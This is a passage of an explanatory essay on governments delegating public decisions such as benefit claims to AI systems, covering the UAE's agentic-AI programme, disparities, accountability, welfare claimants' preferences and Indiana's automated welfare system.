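# Delegating public decisions to autonomous AI systems: unequal effects, human accountability and controlled self-management

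## What it means to delegate public decisions to an AI system

Delegating a public decision to an AI system means giving software the authority to decide a class of cases, such as benefit claims or permit applications, so that its output takes effect unless someone intervenes. An office delegates a decision when it lets software refuse a claim and send the letter, even if an official could reverse the refusal, but not when an official only uses a computer to look up a file. An autonomous system is software that decides and acts on cases without a person approving each one. It may follow fixed rules, calculate a statistical score or use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language.

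Governments delegate decisions mainly to save time and money and to treat similar cases the same way. But a software error can recur in every case of the same type, whereas an official's error usually affects only one. People who have less money, time, skill, legal standing or social acceptance often depend most on public decisions and find it hardest to contest a wrong one. Whether delegation leaves them better or worse off, and who is accountable for the result, depends on what the institution has delegated.

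### The programme in the United Arab Emirates

The federal government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has announced one of the most ambitious delegations so far. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the government would move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to "agentic AI" within two years. The term refers to AI agents, which pursue a goal through several steps, use tools and deal with other parties on behalf of whoever deployed them. In Dubai Media Office's official account, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, Sheikh Mohammed describes models that can "run an independent series of actions without human intervention" and AI that will "even evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time".

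Those phrases cover separate powers. A system that acts without human intervention handles individual cases, while one that introduces improvements changes the procedure for every later case. A system that monitors its own results and changes its procedures is managing itself. This self-management is controlled when people set its limits in advance and can inspect and withdraw it. The April announcement promises a phased rollout with continuous assessment of performance and impact, but does not specify any limits on what a system may change.

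For two years the UAE government will assess ministers, directors general and entities on their ability to adopt the change and how quickly they do so. A minister who delays a launch because tests found errors could therefore score worse than one who launches on time. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in May the minister in charge of the project, Mohammad Al Gergawi, extended the incentive to ordinary staff, whose training in agentic AI will count towards promotions, appointments and performance evaluations.

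Official descriptions of the agents have been more modest. The government launched the first four in May, for procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support, and Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) presents them mostly as help for staff. The customer service agent, for instance, finds information for employees who deal with the public. Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) reported that by August officials were working under the principle "human leads, AI enables" and discussing how to classify tasks. The Arabic term for the technology, used in Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026), literally means "assistant AI".

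The meaning of the 50% target depends on how much authority the agents will hold, which is unclear. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, considers the target achievable if it includes services in which AI only assists, especially simple, high-volume ones. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, he adds that questions of trust, governance and accountability still constrain fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

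On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved a government-wide strategy for agentic AI and a shared platform, FedAI, for building and running the agents. Two days later the government named 17 companies and organisations as its first partners. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's targets, which include training 80,000 federal employees, cutting the time for government operations by at least half, and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. The accuracy target is hard to interpret, because an office that already decides 95% of cases correctly cannot become 90% more accurate. It could remove 90% of its errors, cutting its error rate from 5% to 0.5%, but that target requires a measured starting error rate, and the announcement gives none.

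The firmest results come from automation that predates the programme. The Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MoHRE), which regulates the labour market, reports that it completed about 13 million transactions without human intervention between January and 10 December 2025 (MoHRE, 2025). One of its systems handles quotas, which determine how many work permits a firm may obtain. The system grants first quotas automatically. When a firm asks for more, it uses predictive models to estimate the firm's needs, then approves the request or refers it to a committee. Between February and October, the system automated about 175,000 of 310,000 requests, and the wait for requests that needed no human fell from ten days to one second.

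The ministry also reports a 56% reduction in human effort. This is the same as the share of requests the system took over, so the ministry appears to have assumed that every request takes equal effort. If the system handled the easy requests and left the hard ones to staff, the real saving was smaller.

At the UAE's Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology, some transactions now take five minutes instead of five days, and employees save 14,600 working hours a year, about the work of seven full-time people. Rasheed (2026), in *UAE uses AI to cut industrial transactions*, reports that the ministry first tried the services with 12 of the country's largest factories. Large factories can usually spare someone to deal with permits, so the trial is weak evidence of how the services would work for a workshop with five employees.

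These figures are good evidence that software can process routine applications quickly and in great numbers, but they do not show whether it decides them correctly. MoHRE gives no rate of wrong approvals or refusals and no comparison between large and small firms. The new agents have an even shorter record. Middle East AI News reported that in September 2026 the project was only leaving its first phase, in which ministries had surveyed their services and set priorities, and that the selected services would launch later.

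### One claim and three kinds of system

A payment formula, a risk model and an AI agent go wrong in different ways. In an invented example, a cleaner applies for a rent supplement. The law grants it to anyone whose earnings over the last three months averaged less than 5,000 a month, and counts back pay in the month the person earned it. The cleaner's payslips show 4,000, 4,500 and 7,100, but the last includes 2,000 of back pay from the year before. Without that back pay, the average is 4,533, so the cleaner qualifies.

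A system of fixed rules applies conditions that people have written down. Suppose the programmers forgot the provision on back pay. The software adds the three payslips, divides by three, gets 5,200 and refuses the claim. Every applicant with back pay gets the same wrong answer. But anyone who can read the code can find the error, and correcting it once fixes all future cases.

Statistical scoring uses past cases to estimate how likely it is that a claim contains fraud or error, and the office acts on claims that score above a cut-off. If uneven earnings often accompanied overpayments in the past, the cleaner's payslips might produce a score of 0.74, and an office with a cut-off of 0.70 would suspend the claim and investigate. The cleaner would then be a false flag, an honest and eligible person whom the system has marked for refusal, investigation or suspension. Nobody wrote a rule against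 uneven earnings, so there is no faulty rule to correct. People in irregular work will score above the cut-off more often than people with a fixed salary.

MoHRE uses risk prediction to choose workplaces for inspection. *UAE labour market* (Rasheed, 2026) reports about 212,000 inspection visits in the first half of 2026 and a 15% fall in the number of firms in violation compared with the same period of 2025. Firms may be complying better, or the model may have sent inspectors to the wrong places, leaving workers at dangerous sites with low risk scores without a visit. Inspecting some workplaces at random would help distinguish between these explanations.

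An AI agent would work through the same claim in steps. It reads the application, retrieves the payroll record, finds the jump in pay in the third month and writes to the employer for an explanation. If the employer replies, the agent identifies the back pay and approves the supplement, a better result than the formula or the score produced. If the employer does not reply within five days, the agent closes the claim for lack of evidence. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but together the steps make the cleaner's rent depend on someone else's reply. An investigator can find this fault only with a record of every step.

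### How much authority the system holds

The choice of technology does not determine how much power the software has, because an office could use any of these systems only for advice. A caseworker would then see the recommendation to refuse, read the payslips and decide. Authority stays with the human only as long as they actually examine the case. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reported in September the launch of an AI adviser to the UAE Cabinet, whose title suggests an advisory role.

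An office delegates more when the system's decision stands unless someone overrides it. A refusal then takes effect at once, and to correct it the cleaner has to learn that an objection is possible, collect the documents and wait without the money. It also matters which decisions the system may make alone. An applicant with a doubtful claim loses the supplement if the system may refuse claims, but only waits longer if the system must pass every claim it doesn't approve to a person.

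A system has the most authority when it both makes decisions and changes its own procedure. Suppose the agent finds in its records that claims awaiting an employer's reply seldom end in payment, and it shortens the wait from five days to two. Average processing time falls. But a cleaner whose employer replies on the third day would have received the supplement in March and is refused it in April, although the facts and the law are the same and no official chose the change. The same ability could let a system find and fix the back-pay mistake within days, while a yearly review would leave it uncorrected for months.

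This degree of authority already exists in practice. MoHRE describes its quota system as self-learning and says it analyses new data and firms' operating patterns to refine its estimates of what they need. MoHRE does not mention in the release whether an official approves such changes before they affect decisions, so an outsider cannot tell how tightly the self-management is controlled.

### Delegation by institutions and by people

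An institution can delegate decisions about people to an AI system, and people can also delegate their dealings with the institution. A claimant might use an AI agent to find the right benefit, fill in the form, send the evidence and follow up on the claim.

The UAE government plans to provide its own AI assistant, Mira, which people will address in their own language. Mira is due to start in March 2027 with services such as residency, identity documents and passport renewals, and the government wants all its services on it by the end of that year. According to Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*, it will use information held by government entities to prepare the necessary documents and present them for the user. Al Bayan reported that the Cabinet has instructed every federal entity to connect its services.

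This help could remove much of the administrative burden (the time, documents and effort needed to obtain a decision) for someone who does not know which office to ask or cannot write the official language. But the body that decides the claim also supplies the assistant. If the payroll record misdates the cleaner's back pay, an assistant that fills in the form from government records will copy the mistake, and a deciding system that checks the form against the same records will miss it. A claimant with an independent agent or a lawyer might have sent the payslip as evidence of the correct date. Differences in people's access to agents, and in the quality and number of those agents, can thus lead to differences in power and outcomes, which researchers call agentic inequality.

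### Where a disparity can appear

A disparity is a measured difference between groups. Groups can differ in whether their members get a decision at all, in the errors those decisions contain, and in the consequences of those errors. An institution that measures only errors can miss most of the harm. In an invented example, 1,000 salaried people and 1,000 irregular workers are all entitled to the rent supplement, and a system wrongly refuses 5% of the claims it decides in each group.

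| | Salaried people | Irregular workers |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled to the supplement | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Obtain a decision | 900 | 600 |
| Wrong refusals (5%) | 45 | 30 |
| Successful appeals | 30 | 6 |
| Entitled but without payment | 115 | 424 |

The system's error rate is the same for each group, and it makes fewer errors in total on irregular workers. Yet nearly four times as many irregular workers go without money the law grants them. Most of that gap comes from the 400 who never obtained a decision, perhaps because they could not complete the form or the system could not match their identity documents. The rest comes from appeals. The table also leaves out the effect of a refusal on a household, which may range from reduced savings to eviction.

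Error rates can also differ in practice. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC told Computer Weekly that bias is a particular concern in multilingual and multicultural populations like that of the UAE, and that systems need continued auditing as well as testing before launch.

Automation can also narrow these gaps. MoHRE's system grants first quotas without waiting for an application, and a benefits office that paid the supplement automatically from payroll data would reach many of the 400, though not workers who are paid in cash and appear in no record. Judging the system also requires comparing its results with what happened to similar people when officials decided without it. If only 450 irregular workers used to obtain a decision, the system has improved their access, but it is still far worse than that of salaried people.

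### Who answers for the decision

Accountability for a delegated decision requires a person who can explain it, change it and answer for it. That person must be able to work out why this claim failed and explain it in terms the cleaner can check against the payslips. They must also be able to pay the supplement and correct the procedure for the next applicant. Finally, they must answer to a superior, a court or a parliament, and face consequences if the decision was wrong. Software may produce an explanation and even reverse a refusal, but no one can dismiss it, fine it or make it compensate the cleaner.

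Large organisations tend to divide these abilities among different people. The employee on the telephone can apologise but cannot reopen the file. An engineer at the supplier can change the model but has no duty to the cleaner. The minister is accountable to the public but has never seen the cut-off. Each can truthfully say that someone else is responsible, and the cleaner still does not get the supplement.

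The framework that the UAE Cabinet approved in May 2026 at least makes clear who is in charge: the minister or head of each federal entity leads the team that carries out the change there. The same teams set the targets and indicators for evaluating the transformation, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. A minister who is assessed on speed therefore helps choose the measures of success. Teams could choose wrongful refusals and successful appeals as indicators, but processing times are easier to collect and make the entity look better when published.

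Self-management makes decisions harder to explain. If the agent shortened its waiting period in April, an official who examines the cleaner's refusal in June has to know which version of the procedure was running at the time of the refusal, what that version changed and who allowed the change. An office that keeps no record of these changes can still name someone to take the blame, but that person cannot tell the cleaner what happened.

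## Which decisions should stay with people

An office has to decide whether software should make a decision before it works out who will answer for that decision. Under the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines for AI from 2017, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, that it is hard to see how anyone could break this rule, because in some sense people delegate everything a machine does. He took it to mean that people should delegate knowingly. A public office can easily fail to do so if it means to delegate only the application of a rule but also hands over the choice of what the rule is for.

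### Choosing an aim and applying it

Choosing a programme's aim means deciding whom it serves and which kind of mistake is worse, while applying that aim means working out what it requires for one person. In Los Angeles, where far more people need housing than there are homes available, a scoring form has been used for parts of both tasks.

Housing services there survey homeless people using the VI-SPDAT, which has 34 mostly yes-or-no questions about housing history, risks, daily life and health. Each person's answers are turned into a vulnerability score. According to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), the city's policy recommended permanent supportive housing, an affordable home with health care and other services, for people who scored 12 or more. It recommended short-term help with rent for those who scored 7 or less, and either kind of help for those in between.

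These cut-offs commit the city to giving its most intensive help to the people in the worst condition. Many would defend that aim, but *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) points out that it may not produce the best overall results, such as the fewest people returning to homelessness. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (2023) lists three rival ways to rank applicants: by how badly off they are before getting help, how well off they would be afterwards, or how much the help would improve their lives.

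| Applicant | Chance of having a home in a year, without help | With help | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a long illness | 10% | 35% | 25 points |
| Woman leaving hospital | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
| Night-shift worker living in a car | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

Ranking by need gives the home to the man, ranking by improvement gives it to the woman, and ranking by final result gives it to the worker. Software could apply any of these rules without error. With 100 homes and 100 people in each situation, after a year ranking by need would leave 25 more people housed than no help would, and ranking by improvement would leave 45 more. A city may reasonably accept the lower number to avoid abandoning the people in the worst state, but the city should make that choice, not an engineer who picks the ranking variable. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) separates a system's accuracy on a chosen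 problem from the justification for choosing that problem, which even perfect accuracy does not provide.

The 2023 study of Los Angeles reports that racial groups received housing at equal rates, but Black residents of permanent supportive housing returned to homelessness more often than others. An office there would have met a goal of equal shares of homes, but not a goal of equal chances of staying housed.

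Smaller settings, such as how a score is used, also matter. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that the Los Angeles agency once used scores from 8 to 17 to rank people for supportive housing, and later used the score only to decide who was eligible (accounts of the exact cut-offs differ). That change would alter who gets a home even if the questionnaire stayed the same. Under the ranking, someone who scores 9 waits behind everyone who scores 10 or more, but under the eligibility rule the low score no longer holds them back. A priority rule can also favour a group it doesn't mention. In an example about families and single adults in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026), refugees appear, from a non-refugee's point of view, to have a 26% higher chance of housing. Researchers who build such systems often overlook these questions. *A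 Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) criticises work that treats a prediction of risk as if it determined which harms count and which risks should come first.

A single number can hide a judgement about which error is worse. The office that suspended the cleaner's rent supplement used a fraud score with a cut-off of 0.70. Suppose the score, p, is the true probability that a claim is improper, suspending an honest claim does harm F, and paying an improper one does harm M. Suspending the claim then does less expected harm than paying it when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + M). A cut-off of 0.70 implies that suspending an honest claim is about 2.3 times as bad as paying an improper one, and a cut-off of 0.90 implies that it is nine times as bad. Whoever sets the cut-off is weighing a tenant's missed rent against public money, probably without thinking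 of it that way.

### Who sets the objective

The economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) argues in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* that choices like these are the central conflict over AI. An AI system maximises a measurable objective, while the people it affects want different things. Kasy thinks that controversial systems mostly achieve their objective and that people object to the objective itself, whereas critics usually look for systems that miss their objective. In practice, whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses the objective, and Kasy wants the people affected to share in that choice.

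*The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) expresses the reasoning mathematically. The change in a society's welfare is the sum of everyone's gains and losses, each multiplied by the weight society gives that person. Suppose a faster system spares 900 tenants a delay that each would pay 10 to avoid, but wrongly refuses 10 more tenants, who lose 600 each. With equal weights, the gain of 9,000 exceeds the loss of 6,000. If society counts the losses double because the refused tenants are poorer, they total 12,000 and the office should not launch the system, but testing the software cannot show which weight is right.

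Kasy's account fits the housing queue better than it fits the cleaner's refusal under the fixed formula. In the cleaner's case, nobody disputed the aim, and a public debate about objectives would not have revealed the missing provision on back pay.

David Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's book on the subject, agrees with Kasy that AI is not too technical for public debate, since voters can decide who has the right of way at a crossing without being automotive engineers. Autor expects more resistance to Kasy's remedy, given the condition of Western democracies. But Kasy's proposals go beyond elections and include panels of randomly chosen citizens who deliberate like a jury. Such a panel could consider the question behind the 0.70.

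### Why good results may not be enough

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that delegation could be wrong even if the public has chosen the aim and the system serves it well. Lazar uses "automatic authorities" to mean automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by determining what they may know, what they may have and what options they have. Such power limits people's freedom, places some people above others and takes decisions about a community's shared life away from its members. These objections remain even if good results outweigh them.

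Lazar holds that three things about power must be justified: what people use it for, how they use it and who uses it. Under the "what" standard, power must serve worthwhile ends. Under the "how" standard, those who hold it must treat like cases alike, give reasons that people can understand, let people contest decisions, and face possible dismissal if they persistently misuse their position. Under the "who" standard, they must have the authority to decide.

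Lazar illustrates the question of authority with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Google and Apple provided the technology for phones to warn people of exposure to the virus. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not add to health authorities' own contact tracing. Lazar objects that democratic health authorities should have made that choice, whether or not the companies struck the right balance. The same objection applies when a software supplier sets a benefit office's fraud cut-off, even if the cut-off is a good one.

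In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decision-making, even when nobody intends harm and the results improve. "Algocracy" is government that algorithms organise and constrain. Danaher holds that a legitimate way of making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that relying more on algorithms reduces their scope to do either.

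Danaher argues that people need to know more than a system's general purpose. A taxpayer who knows only that software picks out likely evaders cannot examine the factors behind the selection. Those factors are hard to make public because companies and governments keep them secret, machine learning produces rules that its programmers may be unable to explain, and each program depends on many others. Human review helps less than it seems to, because a judge who cannot understand the system has to rely on experts who can.

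Danaher does not conclude that governments should dismantle these systems. The systems can catch tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. Governments have to weigh those gains against the loss of understanding.

### Officials are opaque and unelected too

This standard may seem odd to people who have dealt with a welfare office, since voters do not choose caseworkers and few claimants ever learn why one caseworker was stricter than another. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that governments build bureaucracies partly to make populations easier to see, but that bureaucracies also create new opacity and then need specialists to manage it.

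Danaher replies that citizens' existing deference to experts is a compromise to improve on if possible, and that data mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. This is partly fair, but it weakens the premise that every citizen must comprehend a decision process before it is legitimate. Hardly any tax office would meet that standard. It is more useful to ask whether a particular delegation makes decisions harder to understand and contest than they were before. Replacing a caseworker's habits with a published formula may make decisions easier to understand and contest.

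Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, takes the objection further, arguing that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to breaches of the public's rights and of the duties owed to it. Algorithmic decision-makers, on this argument, do not seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant way. That may be a good reply to a theory about rule by machines, but it does little to help a benefits office, which still owes the cleaner a lawful decision whether or not its software has any duties.

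Zeynep Pamuk points out in *Beyond Transparency* that when a service becomes automatic, people lose the chance to deal with a person and argue their own case. Pamuk doubts that more technical disclosure will make up for this loss, because most citizens would need experts to interpret what is disclosed. Officials should instead justify in ordinary political terms why the system optimises one measure and not another, how well it does so, and who gains and loses, because claimants can judge those answers without reading code.

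Lazar's standards apply to human officials too, and many officials fail them. But shared software concentrates power more, because one harsh setting affects every claimant, while a harsh caseworker affects only their own. A caseworker, though unelected, also works under a statute and a minister, and a supplier's engineer may not.

The reply weakens Kasy's argument least, because human bureaucracies also pursue aims that somebody chose. Autor notes that Kasy never fully settles whether the argument concerns AI or concentrated corporate power in general. That distinction hardly matters for a public office. Automation may even help there, because it can replace a caseworker's private sense of how suspicious is too suspicious with a cut-off that a council can vote on.

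### What welfare claimants prefer

An office that wants to give the people affected a say might try to save time by polling the general public or asking well-meaning advisers instead. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, tested both shortcuts in three online experiments with 3,249 people. Some participants, chosen at random, answered for themselves. Others answered as they thought the other group would, with claimants answering for non-claimants and vice versa.

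The first experiment had 987 participants in the United States, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, of whom about 20% were claiming welfare. Each participant saw 36 combinations of speed and accuracy for an AI program. Officials took eight weeks, while the AI was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. Participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely an official) to 100 (definitely the AI). The second experiment had 1,462 participants in the United Kingdom, about half of them claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Officials took four weeks, while the AI was up to three weeks faster and wrongly rejected 0% to 20% more claims. The researchers also paid a small bonus for accurate predictions about the other group.

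| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy loss accepted for one week's gain, all participants | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Claimants' support for AI compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' error in predicting claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' error in predicting non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not statistically significant) |

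The third experiment asked 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between pairs of AI programs, so a general dislike of AI could not explain the answers. In this scenario, officials took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30% of claims. For each 1% cut in waiting time, claimants would accept a 0.2-point loss of accuracy and non-claimants a 0.3-point loss. The two groups cared about accuracy about equally, but claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. When non-claimants tried to choose as claimants would, they overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy.

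The differences are modest and the exchange rates are rough. The first two experiments described the AI as making some percentage more errors than officials. If an office wrongly rejects 10 claims in 100, "5% more" could mean 10.5 or 15. The participants also came from an online survey platform, which people who struggle with online forms are unlikely to use, and the claimant groups excluded people who were entitled to a benefit but had never managed to claim it.

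Even so, the results are evidence against both shortcuts. In the American sample, the overall average lies about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' view and 4.7 points from the claimants', because there are more non-claimants. A system tuned to public opinion would therefore mostly reflect the views of people who do not claim benefits. Advisers do not reliably correct for this. In the British experiment, Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted claimants' views better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a current claimant or expected to claim soon. Telling participants that a rejected claimant could appeal to an official also made no significant difference to their preferences, although they believed it.

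An office should therefore ask claimants, including people who gave up on applying, how they would weigh faster decisions against the risk of wrongful refusal. Taxpayers still have a legitimate say in the budget and in who the benefit is for. A survey of either group does not entitle an office to refuse money that the law grants.

### Criteria for refusing delegation

An office can turn these arguments into five conditions to check before it delegates a class of decisions.

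- The responsible authority has agreed on the aim, including which error is worse, and has published it. Otherwise whoever configures the software will settle the dispute.
- The office can undo a wrong decision before it does lasting harm, and can go back to human decisions if the system fails. Withdrawing the software may not be enough: in Kentucky, according to Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, the deskilling of social work outlasted an error-prone fraud detection system.
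- The decision does not depend on judging one person's circumstances in a way that no rule anticipates. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) objects that algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to novel cases. AI agents have weakened that objection, since an agent can look into an unusual payslip. The stronger reason for a human decision is now that some choices require a person who can hear the case and answer for the outcome.
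- Waiting for an official would do more harm than the system's additional errors, if it makes any. How often officials themselves go wrong is a matter for measurement.
- The people subject to the decisions had a say before launch, at a point when they could still change or stop the plan.

Adding up these tests as points would be a mistake, because a disputed aim or an irreversible harm is reason enough to refuse to delegate a decision, however well the system does on the other tests. Harmful delay is a reason to speed up help, but seldom a reason to automate refusals of help. The law may also forbid a solely automated decision that passes every test.

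### A benefit renewal

In the yearly renewal of the cleaner's rent supplement, for example, the legislature has settled the aim and the earnings test, and the decision needs little individual judgement when the records are complete. Delay can be serious, because a payment that stops while the renewal is pending leaves the cleaner as short of rent money as a refusal would.

Approval is a good candidate for delegation. If the records show that the claimant still qualifies, the system can renew the supplement at once, and the office can recover most mistaken payments later, though recovery should not push people into debt. Mistaken refusals are harder to undo, because an official can repay the money after an appeal but cannot restore a tenancy that ended in the meantime. The system should therefore pass doubtful renewals to a person, and the office should keep paying until that person decides.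 The best argument for letting software refuse is that it spares claimants a wait, but continued payment removes most of the harm of waiting. Before launch, the office should ask claimants how they would balance a few weeks' delay against a greater risk of losing the supplement by mistake.

### Removing a child from home

People disagree deeply about how much risk to a child justifies separating a family. Wrongly removing a child can keep them from their parents for months, and wrongly leaving them at home can do far more harm. A later ruling cannot undo the harm in either case. The decision also depends on facts that a risk score captures poorly, such as whether a grandmother can move in this week.

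Child protection agencies already use risk scores, such as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help decide whether to intervene. Pamuk imagines such a system telling parents what to change to keep their child, from arriving on time for appointments to moving house. Because they could lose their child, parents would have to comply whether or not the advice made sense to them. The burden would fall mostly on the poor families whom these agencies disproportionately investigate. Learning that a postcode or a shopping habit might explain the score would not give a parent a reason to accept losing a child. Bogiatzis-Gibbons adds that proposals for governing AI rarely ask whether it should be used in child protection at all, and the families concerned have had little opportunity to raise the question.

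Even when a child is in immediate danger, a duty officer and, where the law requires it, a court should decide whether to remove the child from home. Someone needs to visit within hours, and software can help by alerting the officer. A screening tool may also move a report up the queue, but a person should decide whether to close it. If a low risk score closes a report without a visit, the software has decided that the child stays where they are.

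## Comparing the system with the officials it would replace

If an office's software wrongly refuses more irregular workers than salaried people, that disparity alone does not show whether the office should return to human decisions, because officials may have treated irregular workers worse. The office also needs a record of how the same groups fared under officials. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, argue that policymakers need to know whether an algorithm worsens disparities relative to the human system it replaces. They add that earlier research on this question is limited and has mixed results.

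### Why a gap needs a baseline

In an invented example, three towns buy the same software to decide rent supplement claims. In each town the software wrongly refuses 4% of entitled salaried claimants and 10% of entitled irregular workers, but the towns' officials used to make different mistakes.

| Wrong refusals of entitled claimants | Salaried people | Irregular workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
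| Software, in every town | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| Officials in town A | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| Officials in town B | 3% | 5% | 2 points |
| Officials in town C | 2% | 9% | 7 points |

In town A, both groups have lower error rates under the software, and the gap between them shrinks. In town B, the software doubles the error rate for irregular workers and triples the gap. The gap also shrinks in town C, but only because the error rate rises more for salaried people than for irregular workers. An office that reported only the gap would count town C as a success, so it also needs to report each group's error rate before and after the change.

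Comparing the years before and after a launch is not enough either, since a recession or a change in the law could move the figures at the same time. Researchers therefore often use places without the system as a comparison and calculate a difference in differences:

effect = (change where the system arrived) − (change where it did not)

If the number of people receiving a benefit falls by 3% in offices that use the software and rises by 12% in the others, the software lowered the growth rate by about 15 percentage points, assuming both sets of offices would have followed the same path without it. Researchers can check whether the two sets moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to. Choosing at random which offices or cases get the software avoids most of this problem, because the two sets then differ only by chance.

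### When automation removes help

The largest study of this kind concerns a system that is no longer in use. In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract for IBM to process claims for food aid (SNAP), cash aid for poor families (TANF) and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state wanted to reduce fraud and costs and to let people apply without visiting an office.

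Before IBM's system, a local caseworker in Indiana looked after a set of families and guided them through the forms. IBM replaced those meetings with a website and call centres and put the work into a computerised queue, so a claimant spoke to a different person on every call. State officials still made the final decisions on eligibility, so the system mainly automated the help claimants received with their applications.

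The new process moved work onto claimants, who had to resubmit documents that the state held only on paper. A single missing document could be enough for a denial. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the letters that followed did not identify the mistake. About 11,000 documents were unprocessed in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 had gone missing. The state later sued IBM, and its complaint describes a woman who missed a renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer and lost her benefits even though she had told the call centre.

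The state halted the rollout in January 2009, when the system had reached 59 of 92 counties. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) compared the automated counties with the others, leaving out the two most populous because they resembled none of the automated ones. They linked administrative records on nearly 3 million recipients to tax records. The automated counties were poorer and more rural than the rest, but the share of residents on food aid had moved in parallel in both groups for 18 years.

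In counties that joined in the second and third waves, the share of residents on food aid fell by 3% or less in the first six months. The recession was raising that share in comparison counties elsewhere in the state, so the small drop understates how many people in the automated counties were going without help they would otherwise have received.

| | Food aid | Cash aid | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
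| Change in recipients after one year | −15% | −24% | −4% |
| Usual time between renewals | 6 to 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in the share of recipients leaving each month | 0.74 points | 1.05 points | 0.04 points (not statistically significant) |
| Additional fall in counties with above-median poverty, over three years | 8.3 points | 14.0 points | 1.8 points (not statistically significant) |
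| Remaining difference four years after the system ended | −3% (not statistically significant) | None | −2% |

Cash aid may have lost the most people because its recipients were poorer and less able to cope with paperwork, or because it required paperwork more often. To separate these explanations, Wu and Meyer followed people who had received all three benefits before the change. Over three years, the number of this group on cash aid fell by 11.5% and the number on food aid by 4.2%, while the number on Medicaid hardly changed. Differences in recipients' circumstances cannot explain this pattern, because the same people had started in all three programmes. Administrative burden can explain it, since the programme with the most frequent renewals lost the most people and the one with the least frequent renewals lost the fewest. Medicaid claimants may also have had more help from hospitals and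 doctors, who want their patients to be insured.

The system shut out different people at application than at renewal. After automation, new recipients of food aid in the automated counties had incomes 8.9% lower than new recipients elsewhere, which suggests that the applicants who gave up or failed were better off. Some economists would count that as a benefit of a tedious form, since it leaves the money for those who need it more. The effect reversed at renewal, when people who left food aid in the automated counties had incomes 7.9% lower than people who left it elsewhere. They were also more often disabled and slightly more likely to be non-white.

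Wu and Meyer suggest that paperwork screens out both the least needy, who have little reason to persist, and the neediest, who have the most trouble with it. The least needy are more common among first-time applicants, and the neediest among people facing renewal. An auditor who looked only at the average recipient would have missed this pattern. The system would have appeared to target help more accurately, because those who remained on food aid were slightly poorer on average than earlier recipients.

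Food aid overpayments, which the state aimed to reduce, fell sharply in Indiana compared with the rest of the country after 2008. Some of the people who lost benefits were therefore probably not entitled to them, but the study cannot determine how many, so the fall in the number of recipients also cannot be treated as a count of wrongful refusals. Still, given the incomes and health of the people who lost benefits at renewal, it is unlikely that most of them had stopped needing help.

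Ordinary welfare offices also lose eligible people at renewal, and a fair baseline has to include those losses. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, studied food aid recipients whose renewal interviews fell on different dates. Later interviews, which left less time to rearrange a missed appointment, reduced renewals by 22%. The date would not have mattered if only ineligible people failed to renew. Most of those who dropped out soon returned, but a quarter stayed off food aid for more than a year. Homonoff and Somerville report that the people who lost food aid because of a late interview were as needy as the average participant.

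The number of people on Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, fell by 2% to 3% in the automated counties, although IBM had no part in running that programme. Wu and Meyer suggest that caseworkers had also been helping claimants by telling them about other programmes.

### When automation removes discretion

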